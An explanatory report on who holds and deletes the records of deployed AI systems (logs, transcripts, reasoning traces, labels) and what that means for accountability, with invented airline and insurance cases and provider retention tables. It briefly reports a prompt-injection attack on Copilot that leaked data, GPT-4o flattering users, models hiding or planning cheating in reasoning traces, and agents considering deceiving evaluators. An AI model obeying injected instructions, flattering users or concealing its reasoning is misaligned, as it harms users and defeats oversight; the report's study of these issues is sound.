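# Who controls the records of deployed AI systems, and what that means for accountability

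## What records does an AI system leave, and what can they show?

An AI system's records are the data left by its development, operation and supervision. They include automatic logs, the text of conversations, information the system keeps from one session to the next, and the paperwork of the people who built and approved it. Investigators, courts, regulators and people who believe that a system has harmed them use these records to work out what it did. The company that trained the model (the developer) and the organisation that uses it in a product or a decision (the deployer) hold most of the records, while the person affected often has only a screenshot.

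Records matter more now that companies deploy agents, AI systems that plan and act with little human input. A chatbot's mistake usually shows in its answer, but an agent may take thousands of steps through websites, files and accounts before it reports back. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a test's outcome shows what an agent achieved, but evaluators can learn how and why only from the logs. Their argument is about agents under test, but it also applies to agents working for a bank or an airline.

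### The records of a single session

Suppose an airline runs an AI customer-service agent. A passenger asks to move a flight from Friday to Saturday, but the agent cancels the ticket. This one-minute exchange can leave twelve kinds of record.

| Record | What it is | What it can show in the airline case |
|---|---|---|
| User input | What the person typed or uploaded | Whether the passenger asked for a change or a cancellation |
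| System prompt | Standing instructions that the developer or deployer puts in front of every conversation | Which rules on refunds and changes the agent was working under |
| Retrieved documents | Pages, emails or files that software fetched for the model | Whether the agent had the current fare rules or last year's |
| Tool calls and results | Commands to other software, and the replies | Which command cancelled the ticket, and what came back |
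| Reasoning trace | Text the model writes for itself before it answers or acts, also called its chain of thought | How the agent may have got from "move" to "cancel" |
| Output | The reply to the user | What the passenger read afterwards |
| Model version and settings | The exact model, its randomness setting ("temperature") and the random seed | Which system acted, and what an investigator would have to load to run it again |
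| Stored memory | Information kept from earlier sessions | Whether an old request influenced this one |
| Labels | Categories or scores from a classifier, a program that sorts interactions | Whether a filter flagged the exchange, and as what |
| Summaries | A shortened account of the session | What the airline's staff learned if they never opened the full text |
| Provenance metadata | Information attached to content about its origin and changes | Whether a disputed receipt came from the airline, and whether anyone edited it |
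| Infrastructure logs | Events on servers, networks and accounts | When the command arrived, and under whose credentials |

The full text of one session, with inputs, outputs, tool calls and any reasoning that survives, is its transcript.

The software's configuration determines whether all this still exists a week later. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring programs, has a draft format for calls to AI models. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require the type of operation, the provider and, where available, the model's name, and recommend recording the temperature and the amount of text processed. User messages, replies, system instructions, and the arguments and results of tool calls are "opt-in", so compliant software does not record them by default. This default is reasonable because the text is bulky and often private.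 But a log kept that way would show that the airline's agent called a cancellation tool at 14:02, without showing which booking it cancelled or what the passenger had asked for.

For live products with heavy traffic or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in separate storage with its own access controls and putting a pointer to it in the log. An investigator then needs access to both the log and the stored text. In mid-2026, ISO, the international standards body, was in the final steps of producing a more general standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*.

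Users rarely see the system prompt, which can fully explain an AI system's behavior. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). A user's complete copy of the conversation would have included the strange answers but not the change to the system prompt.

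### Records from a system and records about it

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), which includes a survey of 100 practitioners, distinguishes records *from* a system from records *about* it. Records from a system describe how it ran, and most of the records in the table above are of this kind. Records about a system cover how an organisation commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it, and include risk assessments, training and test data, validation criteria and staff manuals. In the airline's case, they might show who decided that the agent could cancel tickets without asking a human, and what tests the agent had passed by then.

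An episode at OpenAI shows why an investigator may need both. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users to an absurd degree. Any transcript from those days could show the flattery, but the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. Ezell and colleagues report the company's hypothesis that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to produce the behavior. An outsider could not have formed that hypothesis from conversations alone, because it depended on knowing what OpenAI had changed in training.

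Software writes some records automatically. Others exist only if a person writes them, such as a programmer's note giving the reason for a code change. Chappidi and colleagues call the first kind passive and the second active. The reasons for human decisions mostly need active recording, so if nobody wrote them down at the time, a later search of the servers will not recover them.

### Logs and audit trails

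A log is an automatic, time-ordered record of events. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, including who accessed the system and what operations they performed. Its fullest definition of an *audit trail* is stricter, requiring a record sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events around an operation, from its inception to its result. The term is also used more loosely, since another definition in the same entry requires only a record of who accessed the system and what they did.

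Suppose the airline keeps its transcripts in one database and its booking events in another, with clocks that disagree by a few minutes and no shared session number. These two logs form an audit trail only if somebody can confidently match the agent's command to the cancelled ticket, and can still do so after routine deletion has run.

AI agents leave long trails of records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, argues that reporters should describe an agent incident as a trajectory, the path of steps that led to the harmful state. It also recommends that they collect as much as they can of the model's context along the way, meaning all the text and other data available to the model for processing. The paper lists collecting and storing this material efficiently as an open research problem.

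Combining the records is a separate problem. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) noted that investigators may have to combine the logs of several agents when one continues another's work. Even in tests, according to Kirgis and colleagues, information about what the agent saw is spread across the test itself, the software around the model and the model's provider. In a commercial product, those parts often belong to different companies.

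### The flight recorder and the "ethical black box"

Aviation worked on this problem decades earlier. Larger aircraft began carrying flight data recorders in 1958, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). The first ones recorded little more than navigation data, the position of the aircraft's control surfaces and the pilots' movements of the controls. Modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters, including autopilot settings. Cars and lorries have a similar but simpler device, the event data recorder.

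Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, applied the idea to robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They proposed that robots and autonomous systems continuously record sensor and internal status data, so that investigators could discover how and why a machine had caused an accident. In the draft standard that Winfield and colleagues published five years later, data flows only from robot to recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. Every entry has a date and time, with a separate field for the time on the robot's own clock in case it differs from the recorder's. The standard requires the name and contact details of a responsible person, but the field for the robot's decision and the reason for it is optional.

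Flight recorders and car recorders are designed to overwrite old data with new. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) says that a flight recorder holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. That suits a crash, which is noticed immediately, but it would suit an AI system less well where the harm is a refused loan or a wrong entry in a file that nobody notices for months.

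The comparison with a flight recorder fails in another way for reasoning traces, because the model writes the trace and then works from it. A log of tool calls is fairly close to a flight recorder, since the surrounding software writes it. Training can also change what appears in a reasoning trace. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and others in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. The company that runs an AI system is usually the first to read its logs, whereas accident investigation boards independent of the airline read flight recorders.

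### What happened, why, and would it happen again?

An investigator may want to know what a system did, why it did it, and whether it would do the same again. These questions require different records, and a record that is enough to answer one can be useless for another.

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that researchers reported to Microsoft in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. This technique is called prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories describe what happened, but Ezell and colleagues could only suggest possible reasons why. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues write that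 investigators would need the email as Copilot took it in, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces to decide between these explanations. Investigators would also need documents on Copilot's defences and the later patch to judge whether the fix was adequate.

The main evidence of *what happened* is the sequence of tool calls, results and outputs, with their times. Records of the tool's state before and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart, also help. Even a good transcript can miss something. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that operates a web browser, whose snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

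Explaining why a system acted as it did requires the model's full input and, if one exists, its reasoning trace. Outputs alone are not enough because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same result as one that never considered it. An investigator could use the trace to tell the two apart, and in tests of OpenAI models, researchers have read plans to cheat, stated plainly in the traces. But Ezell and colleagues warn, citing work from 2023, that the written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced the action. An investigator should treat the trace as one piece of evidence and check it against the tool calls.

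Records of past behaviour cannot show on their own whether a system would do the same thing again. The usual way to find out is replay, which means running the same model again from a recorded point. Replay requires the complete input, the exact model version, the settings and the same software environment. It also requires access to the model, which only the developer may be able to grant. Using the same random seed helps, though OpenTelemetry says only that it makes the same result more likely.

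### Who owes an account, and to whom

Records matter for accountability when somebody has to answer for what is in them. Much of the literature on algorithms borrows its definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union by Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum, which may question that account and reach a verdict. The actor may then face consequences, from a fine to bad publicity.

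In an accountability process, the actor informs the forum, which questions the actor and then passes judgment. Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences. Bovens includes it because without it the actor is merely supplying information. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency, since publishing documents may help a forum but does not guarantee that any particular body will examine them.

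Chappidi and colleagues apply this model to algorithmic systems. In the airline example, the actor is the airline, the company that trained the AI model, or both. The agent is not an actor, because only people and organisations count as actors in this scheme. The forum might be a court, a consumer regulator or a data protection authority. The passenger counts as a forum only if the airline owes her an explanation and may face consequences for a bad one. Outsiders also face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that it is hard to tell who should answer for it. The problem gets worse when a developer, a deployer and several tool suppliers are all involved in one cancelled ticket.

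Shi and DiFranzo (2026) stress in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a log is only evidence within an accountability relationship. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems to see which controls a reader could clearly identify. Monitoring traces were clear in 37, recovery (the means of undoing a wrong action) in 2, and a way for people to challenge an action in 1. The sample was hand-picked and does not cover controls that companies keep private. Still, the imbalance suggests that the field has put far more work into describing what agents do than into letting anyone dispute it.

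The actor usually holds the evidence because the records are by-products of running the system and accumulate on the machines of whoever runs it. Users hold some records, such as their account settings and the permissions they gave an agent. Developers and deployers hold the system information and reasoning traces that others lack, and Ezell and colleagues add that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Public databases of AI incidents cannot supply these missing records, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which seldom include logs. When a user reports a problem to OpenAI, the report can include a conversation ID, which the company's staff can use to look up the logs and metadata. The forum's first stage, being informed, therefore depends on the actor, unless the forum has the power to demand the records itself.

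## Who holds each record, and who can delete it?

An AI product usually involves several companies, and each keeps its own records for its own length of time. The record holder is whoever can in practice read, keep, delete or hand over a record. This may be a company the affected person has never heard of.

### A refused claim, six months later

In an invented case, a pipe bursts in a woman's kitchen and she claims for the damage. Her insurer handles claims with an AI agent from a software vendor. The vendor built the agent on a developer's model, which it reaches through an API (a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's). It runs the rest of the product on servers rented from a cloud company. On 2 March the agent refuses the claim because, according to the letter, she never sent a plumber's report. She did send one. She spends months arguing by phone and files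 a formal objection on 2 September.

The periods below are invented too, although the developer's match terms that real companies publish.

| Record | Holder | Kept for | Who can delete it | What the claimant can see | On 2 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal letter | Claimant and insurer | No limit | Each, its own copy | All of it | Exists |
| Claim file, with the plumber's report | Insurer | 7 years | Insurer | What she sent in | Exists |
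| Entry in the claims database | Insurer | 7 years | Insurer | Nothing | Exists |
| Transcript, with retrieved documents and tool calls | Vendor | 90 days | Vendor | Nothing | Gone since 31 May |
| Copy of prompts and responses | Developer | 30 days | Developer | Nothing | Gone since 1 April |
| Full reasoning trace | Developer | 30 days at most | Developer | Nothing | Gone since 1 April |
| Safety classifier's score | Developer | 7 years, for flagged exchanges only | Developer | Nothing | Probably none, as the claim was ordinary |
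| System prompt | Vendor | No limit, in a code archive | Vendor | Nothing | Exists, if the vendor knows which version ran |
| Agent's stored memory of the customer | Vendor | Until the agent rewrites it | Vendor | Nothing | Exists, perhaps changed |
| The model | Developer | Until the developer retires it | Developer | Nothing | Exists, perhaps in a newer version |
| Server and network logs | Cloud company and vendor | 1 year | Each, its own | Nothing | Exist |
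| Tests and approvals from before launch | Insurer, vendor and developer | Several years | Each, its own | Nothing | Exist |

The surviving records prove that the plumber's report reached the insurer on 27 February and that the agent marked the claim as refused on 2 March, but they don't show whether the agent ever opened the report. The insurer's document store may have failed to deliver it, the model may have misread it, or the vendor may have instructed the agent to accept reports only from approved plumbers. Each explanation would put a different company at fault, and the transcript was the best evidence for choosing between them. It was deleted routinely, not to hide anything, while the claimant was on the phone.

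An earlier objection would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the deletion. The claimant could not ask the vendor to stop it, because she did not know the vendor existed. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator can have a complete technical trace of an action while the person affected has no notice of the action, no identifier for it and no way to get it corrected. Here, the claimant has a claim number, but the vendor files its transcripts by session number.

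### What the developers keep

OpenAI stores two types of data from its API. Abuse monitoring logs, which it uses to enforce its rules, can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and by default it keeps them for up to 30 days. "Application state" is the data a feature must store to work, and OpenAI keeps some of it, including agents and conversation threads, until the customer deletes it. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the transcripts of Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers, also persist until the customer deletes them. If the vendor had built its claims agent on one of these services, the transcript could still have existed in September, so a programmer's choice of interface can determine whether the evidence survives.

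Anthropic's pages differ slightly on how long the company keeps data from ordinary API requests. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company deletes it within 30 days, while *API and data retention* says the company does not retain prompts and outputs by default, except for its most capable models, where it keeps them for 30 days. Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy for the Gemini API says Google keeps prompts, any added context and outputs for 55 days.

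People who use a chatbot directly have different terms, which appear in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Business accounts also involve an administrator. The main retention periods in late 2026 were as follows.

| Type of record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
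| Saved consumer chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them; up to 5 years in de-identified training data if the user allows training | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted consumer chats | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read them |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business accounts | 72 hours |
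| Business chat accounts | Administrator sets the period, minimum 90 days | Account owner sets the period, minimum 30 days | Administrator controls the activity record |
| Ordinary API requests | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days |
| Flagged content | Beyond 30 days where reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years | Prompts up to 90 days on Google Cloud |
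| Zero data retention | On approval, for some API services | On approval, with special conditions for the newest models | Cloud customers with a "Master Agreement" are exempt by default from the logging of flagged prompts |

Deleting a chat does not remove every copy of its data. Once Google's human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Deleting a ChatGPT chat does not delete files the user saved separately, and OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days does not cover those it has already separated from the user's account. Legal duties can override all of these periods, and OpenAI has already had to explain to its users a court order that affected their data.

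An employer may be able to see chats that the employee who typed them cannot. Suppose a clerk at the insurer used a temporary chat in ChatGPT Enterprise to polish the refusal letter. The chat would not appear in the clerk's history, but the employer could retrieve it for 30 days through OpenAI's Compliance API, which exports company records. The minimum periods for business accounts come from OpenAI's entry in Slack's app directory and Anthropic's instructions to account owners. Anthropic stores transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines, in programs such as Claude Code, for six years unless the organisation has set another period. Users of work and school Google accounts could not always delete their own chats, but the University of Michigan's *Delete and start temporary chats in Google Gemini* announced that the university's users now could.

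Anthropic keeps flagged content longer to enforce its usage policy. If its systems flag a chat, it may keep the text for two years and the classifier's score for seven, so the score can remain for about five years after the text is deleted. A wrongly refused insurance claim is unlikely to be flagged, because the text is polite and contains no request for malware or weapons. Among ordinary API requests, the text that Anthropic keeps past the usual 30 days is therefore mainly text that looks like misuse by a user, which may not include cases where a third party was harmed.

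### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's responses after answering a request. OpenAI and Anthropic grant it to approved business customers for some services, but do not offer it for ordinary consumer chats. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reason to want it because their prompts may contain other people's secrets.

Providers keep some data even under zero data retention arrangements. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep the text of any session they flag for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them. It can also exclude particular models from a customer's arrangement, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. If an agent sends data to an outside tool, the tool's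 owner decides how long to keep it.

With zero data retention, the developer in the insurance case would not have kept a copy of the exchange. That would have been better for the claimant's privacy, because one fewer company would hold the details of her home and finances, but it would have made the vendor's account harder to check. Under the default terms, the developer and the vendor, which have different interests, hold overlapping records for 30 days, so an investigator could compare the two instead of relying on the vendor's transcript alone.

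In 2026 the companies began to restrict zero data retention for their strongest models, and then to redesign it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models for which the company requires at least 30 days of retention by default, beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so software that checks each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the pattern. Many customers in regulated industries found retention by Anthropic hard to accept, so the company responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data, and the alerts go to the customer. During the rollout, Anthropic also offered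 eligible customers temporary zero data retention on the Fable models.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but does not see the text unless the customer chooses to share it, for example to appeal a decision.

Both designs move the full record from the developer to its customer, so the developer could truthfully tell a court that it does not have the text. In the insurance case, the customer is the vendor that holds the API account, so the insurer would still have to ask the vendor for the transcript. Neither announcement describes any way for the people a customer makes decisions about to access the record.

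### The same model through a rented cloud

Buying a model through a cloud company can also change who holds the records. When customers use Claude through Anthropic's own API or Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic is the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the data processor. Google Cloud sells one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages, and the data processor differs accordingly. A lawyer who knows only that the insurer's agent runs on Claude in Google's cloud therefore can't tell which company to ask for the records.

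Retention periods differ as well. For most Gemini models on its cloud platform, Google may log a prompt for abuse monitoring if its classifiers detect suspicious activity. A request that led to an ordinary insurance refusal would leave no such copy there, but Google would keep one for 55 days if the same request went through the Gemini API. Google logs all prompts and responses for Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra and keeps them for up to 30 days. Customers who use Claude Fable 5 on the platform must also agree to share this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

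### When the deployer runs the model itself

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. If the insurer ran such a model on its own machines, no developer would receive the prompts, so none could delete or withhold a copy. The insurer could record every input, output and reasoning trace, and save the exact version that refused the claim to load again in September.

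*Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026) divides a deployer's access into four layers: the data, the model, the infrastructure it runs on, and the interactions with it, such as prompts, tool calls and logs. A regulated business that uses a model through an API typically controls its own data and can often arrange to log inputs, outputs and tool calls. It usually has no access to the weights and rarely has access to internal traces, and the supplier may replace the model. Running an open-weight model removes most of these limits, but the business generally still can't access the developer's training data, and if it rents the servers, the cloud company still holds some of the infrastructure logs.

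An insurer that hosts its own model can keep a full record, but only if someone switches on text logging, which common monitoring formats leave off by default. The insurer could also delete every copy. Self-hosting is the best case for the claimant if the insurer is careful and the worst if it is careless or dishonest, because no outside company has even a 30-day copy to check the insurer's account against.

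### What a contract can secure

Deployers that do not run the model have to obtain access by contract. Lim lists terms they may need to negotiate that a holder of the weights would not need to: complete logs of inputs and outputs, notice of incidents and model version changes, rights to audit the supplier, and access for regulators.

Export is probably the most useful of these for a late complaint. If the vendor had to copy each transcript into the insurer's claim file on the day of the decision, the transcript would last seven years instead of 90 days. An audit right is weaker on its own, because an auditor who arrives in September can inspect only what the vendor still has. Notice of model changes costs little and lets the insurer identify which system made a decision, but it does not keep the old model available.

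Customers can already keep copies of some records themselves or with another company. OpenAI retains the logs on its compliance platform for 30 days, and advises customers who want them for longer to download them continuously. Anthropic has a trial feature that sends records of API activity to a monitoring service of the customer's choice, where that service's retention rules apply. A contract for access to records needs careful wording, because OpenAI's "audit logs" for its API platform cover administrative events, such as a new user or a changed access key, and do not contain prompts or responses. An insurer whose contract promised it "audit logs" could receive all of them and find nothing in them about the plumber's report.

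The insurer's rights also depend on the vendor's contract with the developer, because the vendor cannot pass on a right it never obtained. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied this problem with a bank's software and compliance teams. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model is responsible for the system's compliance, but needs technical information from the model's developer to demonstrate it. Without that information, the deployer may struggle to oversee the system, and the lack of it ultimately affects the person the system assesses.

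Lim adds that suppliers can revoke contractual access, that a buyer with only one realistic supplier has little bargaining power, and that logs are of little use to an organisation whose staff cannot interpret them. The claimant has no say in either contract. In some sectors, laws set minimum retention periods regardless of what the parties agree.

### How much do missing logs matter?

Lim also ran a simulation to estimate how missing access affects control and diagnosis. It modelled an office that sorts disputed payments, in which a software agent reviews each case and recommends, for example, holding the money, releasing it or passing the case to a human. Lim defined 20 access profiles, which differed in seven respects:

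- logs of inputs and outputs
- logs of tool calls
- a checkpoint that can stop an action before it happens
- access to internal traces
- control over the model version
- support from the supplier
- the range of tools open to the agent

The simulation combined each profile with ten control methods and three scripted agents. One agent was honest but occasionally wrong, one was careless, and one chose failures that were hard to see when access was weak. With three alarm thresholds, three audit budgets and five random seeds, this made 27,000 combinations. Each ran on 50 invented cases, for a total of 1.35 million. A failure counted as diagnosed if the evidence available under that profile was enough to reconstruct what had happened.

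| Access | Level | Diagnosis succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output logs | None | 0% |
| | Partial | 37.41% |
| | Complete | 78.57% |
| Internal traces | None | 50.86% |
| | Limited | 74.69% |
| | Full | 100% |
| Model version | Can change without notice | 5.31% |
| | Supplier gives notice | 83.00% |
| | Fixed | 99.87% |

All the data come from a simulation that used no real payments, customers or contracts, and its agents were simple scripts rather than language models. The program applied a rule that Lim had to choose about how much evidence was enough, and no investigator attempted a diagnosis, so the results partly restate Lim's assumptions. Lim acknowledges that the 100% figure follows from how the full-access condition was built. The decimals reflect the number of runs and don't measure anything about real firms.

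The differences between levels in the table may also have more than one cause, because Lim selected the 20 profiles by hand instead of testing every combination. Profiles without version control may have lacked other things too, and the 5.31% may partly reflect those. The simulation therefore cannot predict how many refused claims an insurer could explain with complete logs, or how much the insurer would gain from a notice clause alone. It does give a reason to test whether knowing the model version matters as much as having the text. Lim proposes repeating the exercise with real language models and surveying which suppliers offer log export, fixed model versions and access for regulators.

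## What is lost when only labels, scores or summaries survive?

Anthropic may keep a classifier's score for a flagged chat for years after it deletes the chat. Companies reduce many records to a category, a number or a short summary, and either delete the original text or let nobody outside read it. These reduced records are cheap to store and reveal little about anyone, but nobody can use them to reconstruct what happened or check that they were right.

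### Why a label cannot be turned back into text

Many different texts receive the same label. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes using a model to sort messages into 24 categories and includes the instructions given to the model. The examples for "relationships and personal reflection" include a question about a tenth anniversary, a user who feels worried and another who is happy about a promotion. Someone who has only the label cannot tell the worried user from the happy one. A choice among 24 categories carries at most 4.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 24), less than the 8 bits a computer normally uses to store a single letter.

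The loss matters most when someone asks a question that the labels' designers didn't anticipate. A health regulator, for example, might want to know how many users seemed to be in distress. None of the 24 categories is "distress", and distressed users would be scattered across several, including health and how-to advice. To count them, the regulator would have to write a definition of distress and have someone apply it to the text, because the labels alone don't identify these users.

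Once the original text is gone, labeling mistakes become permanent, because a wrong label looks the same as a right one. Scores also depend on the version of the classifier. After retraining, a score of 0.7 may mean something different from a 0.7 the year before, and the only way to find out is to run the new version on the old text. A summary keeps more than a label, but what to leave out was decided before anyone knew what the dispute would be about.

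### One flag rate, very different amounts of harm

Suppose 1,000 of a company's 1,000,000 conversations (0.1%) are harmful. Its classifier correctly flags 900 of the harmful conversations (90%) and wrongly flags 9,990 of the harmless ones (1%). Only 8.3% of the 10,890 flags are correct, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

The company then deletes the text and publishes the flag rate, 1.089%. An outsider who wants to know how much harm there was has to work backwards. Call the flag rate *f*, the harmful share *p*, the share of harmful conversations that the classifier catches *s*, and the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate) *e*. Then:

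*f* = *s* × *p* + *e* × (1 − *p*), so *p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

With the company's stated error rates, the estimated share of harmful conversations, *p*, is 0.1%. If the false-positive rate were actually 0.8%, the same flag rate would imply that 0.32% of conversations were harmful, over three times as many. If it were 1.089%, false positives alone would account for the flag rate, and there might be no harmful conversations. An error of a few tenths of a percentage point in the false-positive rate, which the company measured itself, can therefore greatly change the estimate.

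A random sample of the raw text would settle the matter.

| | If 1% of harmless chats are flagged | If 0.8% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 3,240 |
| Harmful and flagged | 900 | 2,916 |
| Harmless but flagged | 9,990 | 7,974 |
| Total flagged | 10,890 | 10,890 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.3% | 26.8% |
| Harmful chats expected in a random 10,000 of all chats | 10 | 32 |
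| Harmful chats expected in a random 500 of the flagged chats | 41 | 134 |

Reading 500 flagged conversations would be enough to tell these two cases apart, because a sample expected to contain 41 harmful conversations would very rarely contain 134 by chance. It would not test the claim that the classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations, because those it missed are among the 989,110 it did not flag. Only about one in 10,000 of those is harmful in the first case and three in 10,000 in the second, so checking for misses takes a far larger sample. The readers would also have to agree on what counts as harmful.

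### A million ChatGPT conversations that no researcher read

Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, sampled from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. They excluded several groups, including users who had opted out of model training and users who gave their age as under 18. Software removed personal details, and a model labelled each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Nobody on the research team saw the text. By these labels, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year, and 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection.

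To test the labels, annotators at OpenAI sorted up to 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of another company's chatbot had agreed to share. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| What the classifier judged | Model and most common human label | Two humans, on average |
|---|---|---|
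| Whether the message was for work | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Whether the user was asking, doing or expressing | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Whether the user seemed satisfied | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The model's apparent lead over the humans on the first three tasks is inflated, because the model is compared with the most common of three human labels. That is an easier target than one person's label, since individual slips tend to cancel out. On a measure that treats the model as one more annotator, agreement on the work question barely changes, from 0.66 to 0.68. The annotators also read a one-sentence summary written by a model instead of the earlier messages in each conversation, so the human check on the labels relied partly on a summary.

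The work figures are therefore fairly reliable, the satisfaction figures are weak, and the topic shares fall in between. On the WildChat messages, the model chose "self-expression" topics, which include relationships and personal reflection, less often than the humans did, so the true share for relationships and personal reflection may be higher than 1.9%. Another 2025 study, based on online posts, ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues attribute that result to an unrepresentative sample. They are probably right, given the size of the gap, but outsiders cannot read a few hundred ChatGPT conversations to check.

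OpenAI is in a better position because it could apply a new definition to the chats it still stores. Chatterji and colleagues released labels for 100,000 WildChat messages, which outsiders can use to test the classifier, but not to test its results on ChatGPT.

### Clio and the questions nobody could check

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for studying conversations, which does not need a fixed list of categories. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants done. Software groups similar answers and drops groups with too few accounts or conversations. Another model then writes a title and short description for each group, and analysts see those.

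Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew, and it sorted 94% of them into the correct category out of 20. On a similar set about worrying subjects, such as drug manufacturing, it sorted 84% correctly. They also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the failures were long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. If only such a summary survived, a reader could see one alarming question and not know that the rest of the conversation was ordinary work.

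The team also used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which required the conversations themselves and not just the classifiers' flags. A model scored how concerning each conversation was, and the team examined groups where these scores disagreed with the flags. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The new scores came from a model too. The team had checked them against human ratings, but treated them as correct for this comparison.

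Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. It would also miss a single wronged customer, since its privacy rules remove small groups.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, use the tool, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, to study their own questions. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The teams received only categories and percentages, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic reports that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because no one can read the text. Some questions that worked well when the teams first tested them on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

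Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected a misphrased prompt. If a question asks for a problem in every conversation and doesn't allow the answer "none", Claude will name one every time. Descriptions can also exaggerate, so that agreeing with a user becomes "uncritical sycophancy". The 2024 accuracy figures cover conversation topics, and Anthropic warns against citing them for judgments about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings, which the Oxford study examined. It also advises against using the open-ended categories to estimate how common a harm is.

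### Police reports without a first draft

Unlike research labels, police reports can affect a person's liberty. Draft One, a program from the police-equipment company Axon, drafts a report from the audio of an officer's body camera. The officer fills the gaps, corrects mistakes, signs a statement that they have reviewed the text, and can paste it into the department's records. At the time of a July 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the draft disappeared as soon as the officer closed the window. If the final report said that a suspect had made a threatening gesture, nobody could later tell whether the officer had seen it or the software had inferred it from the audio.

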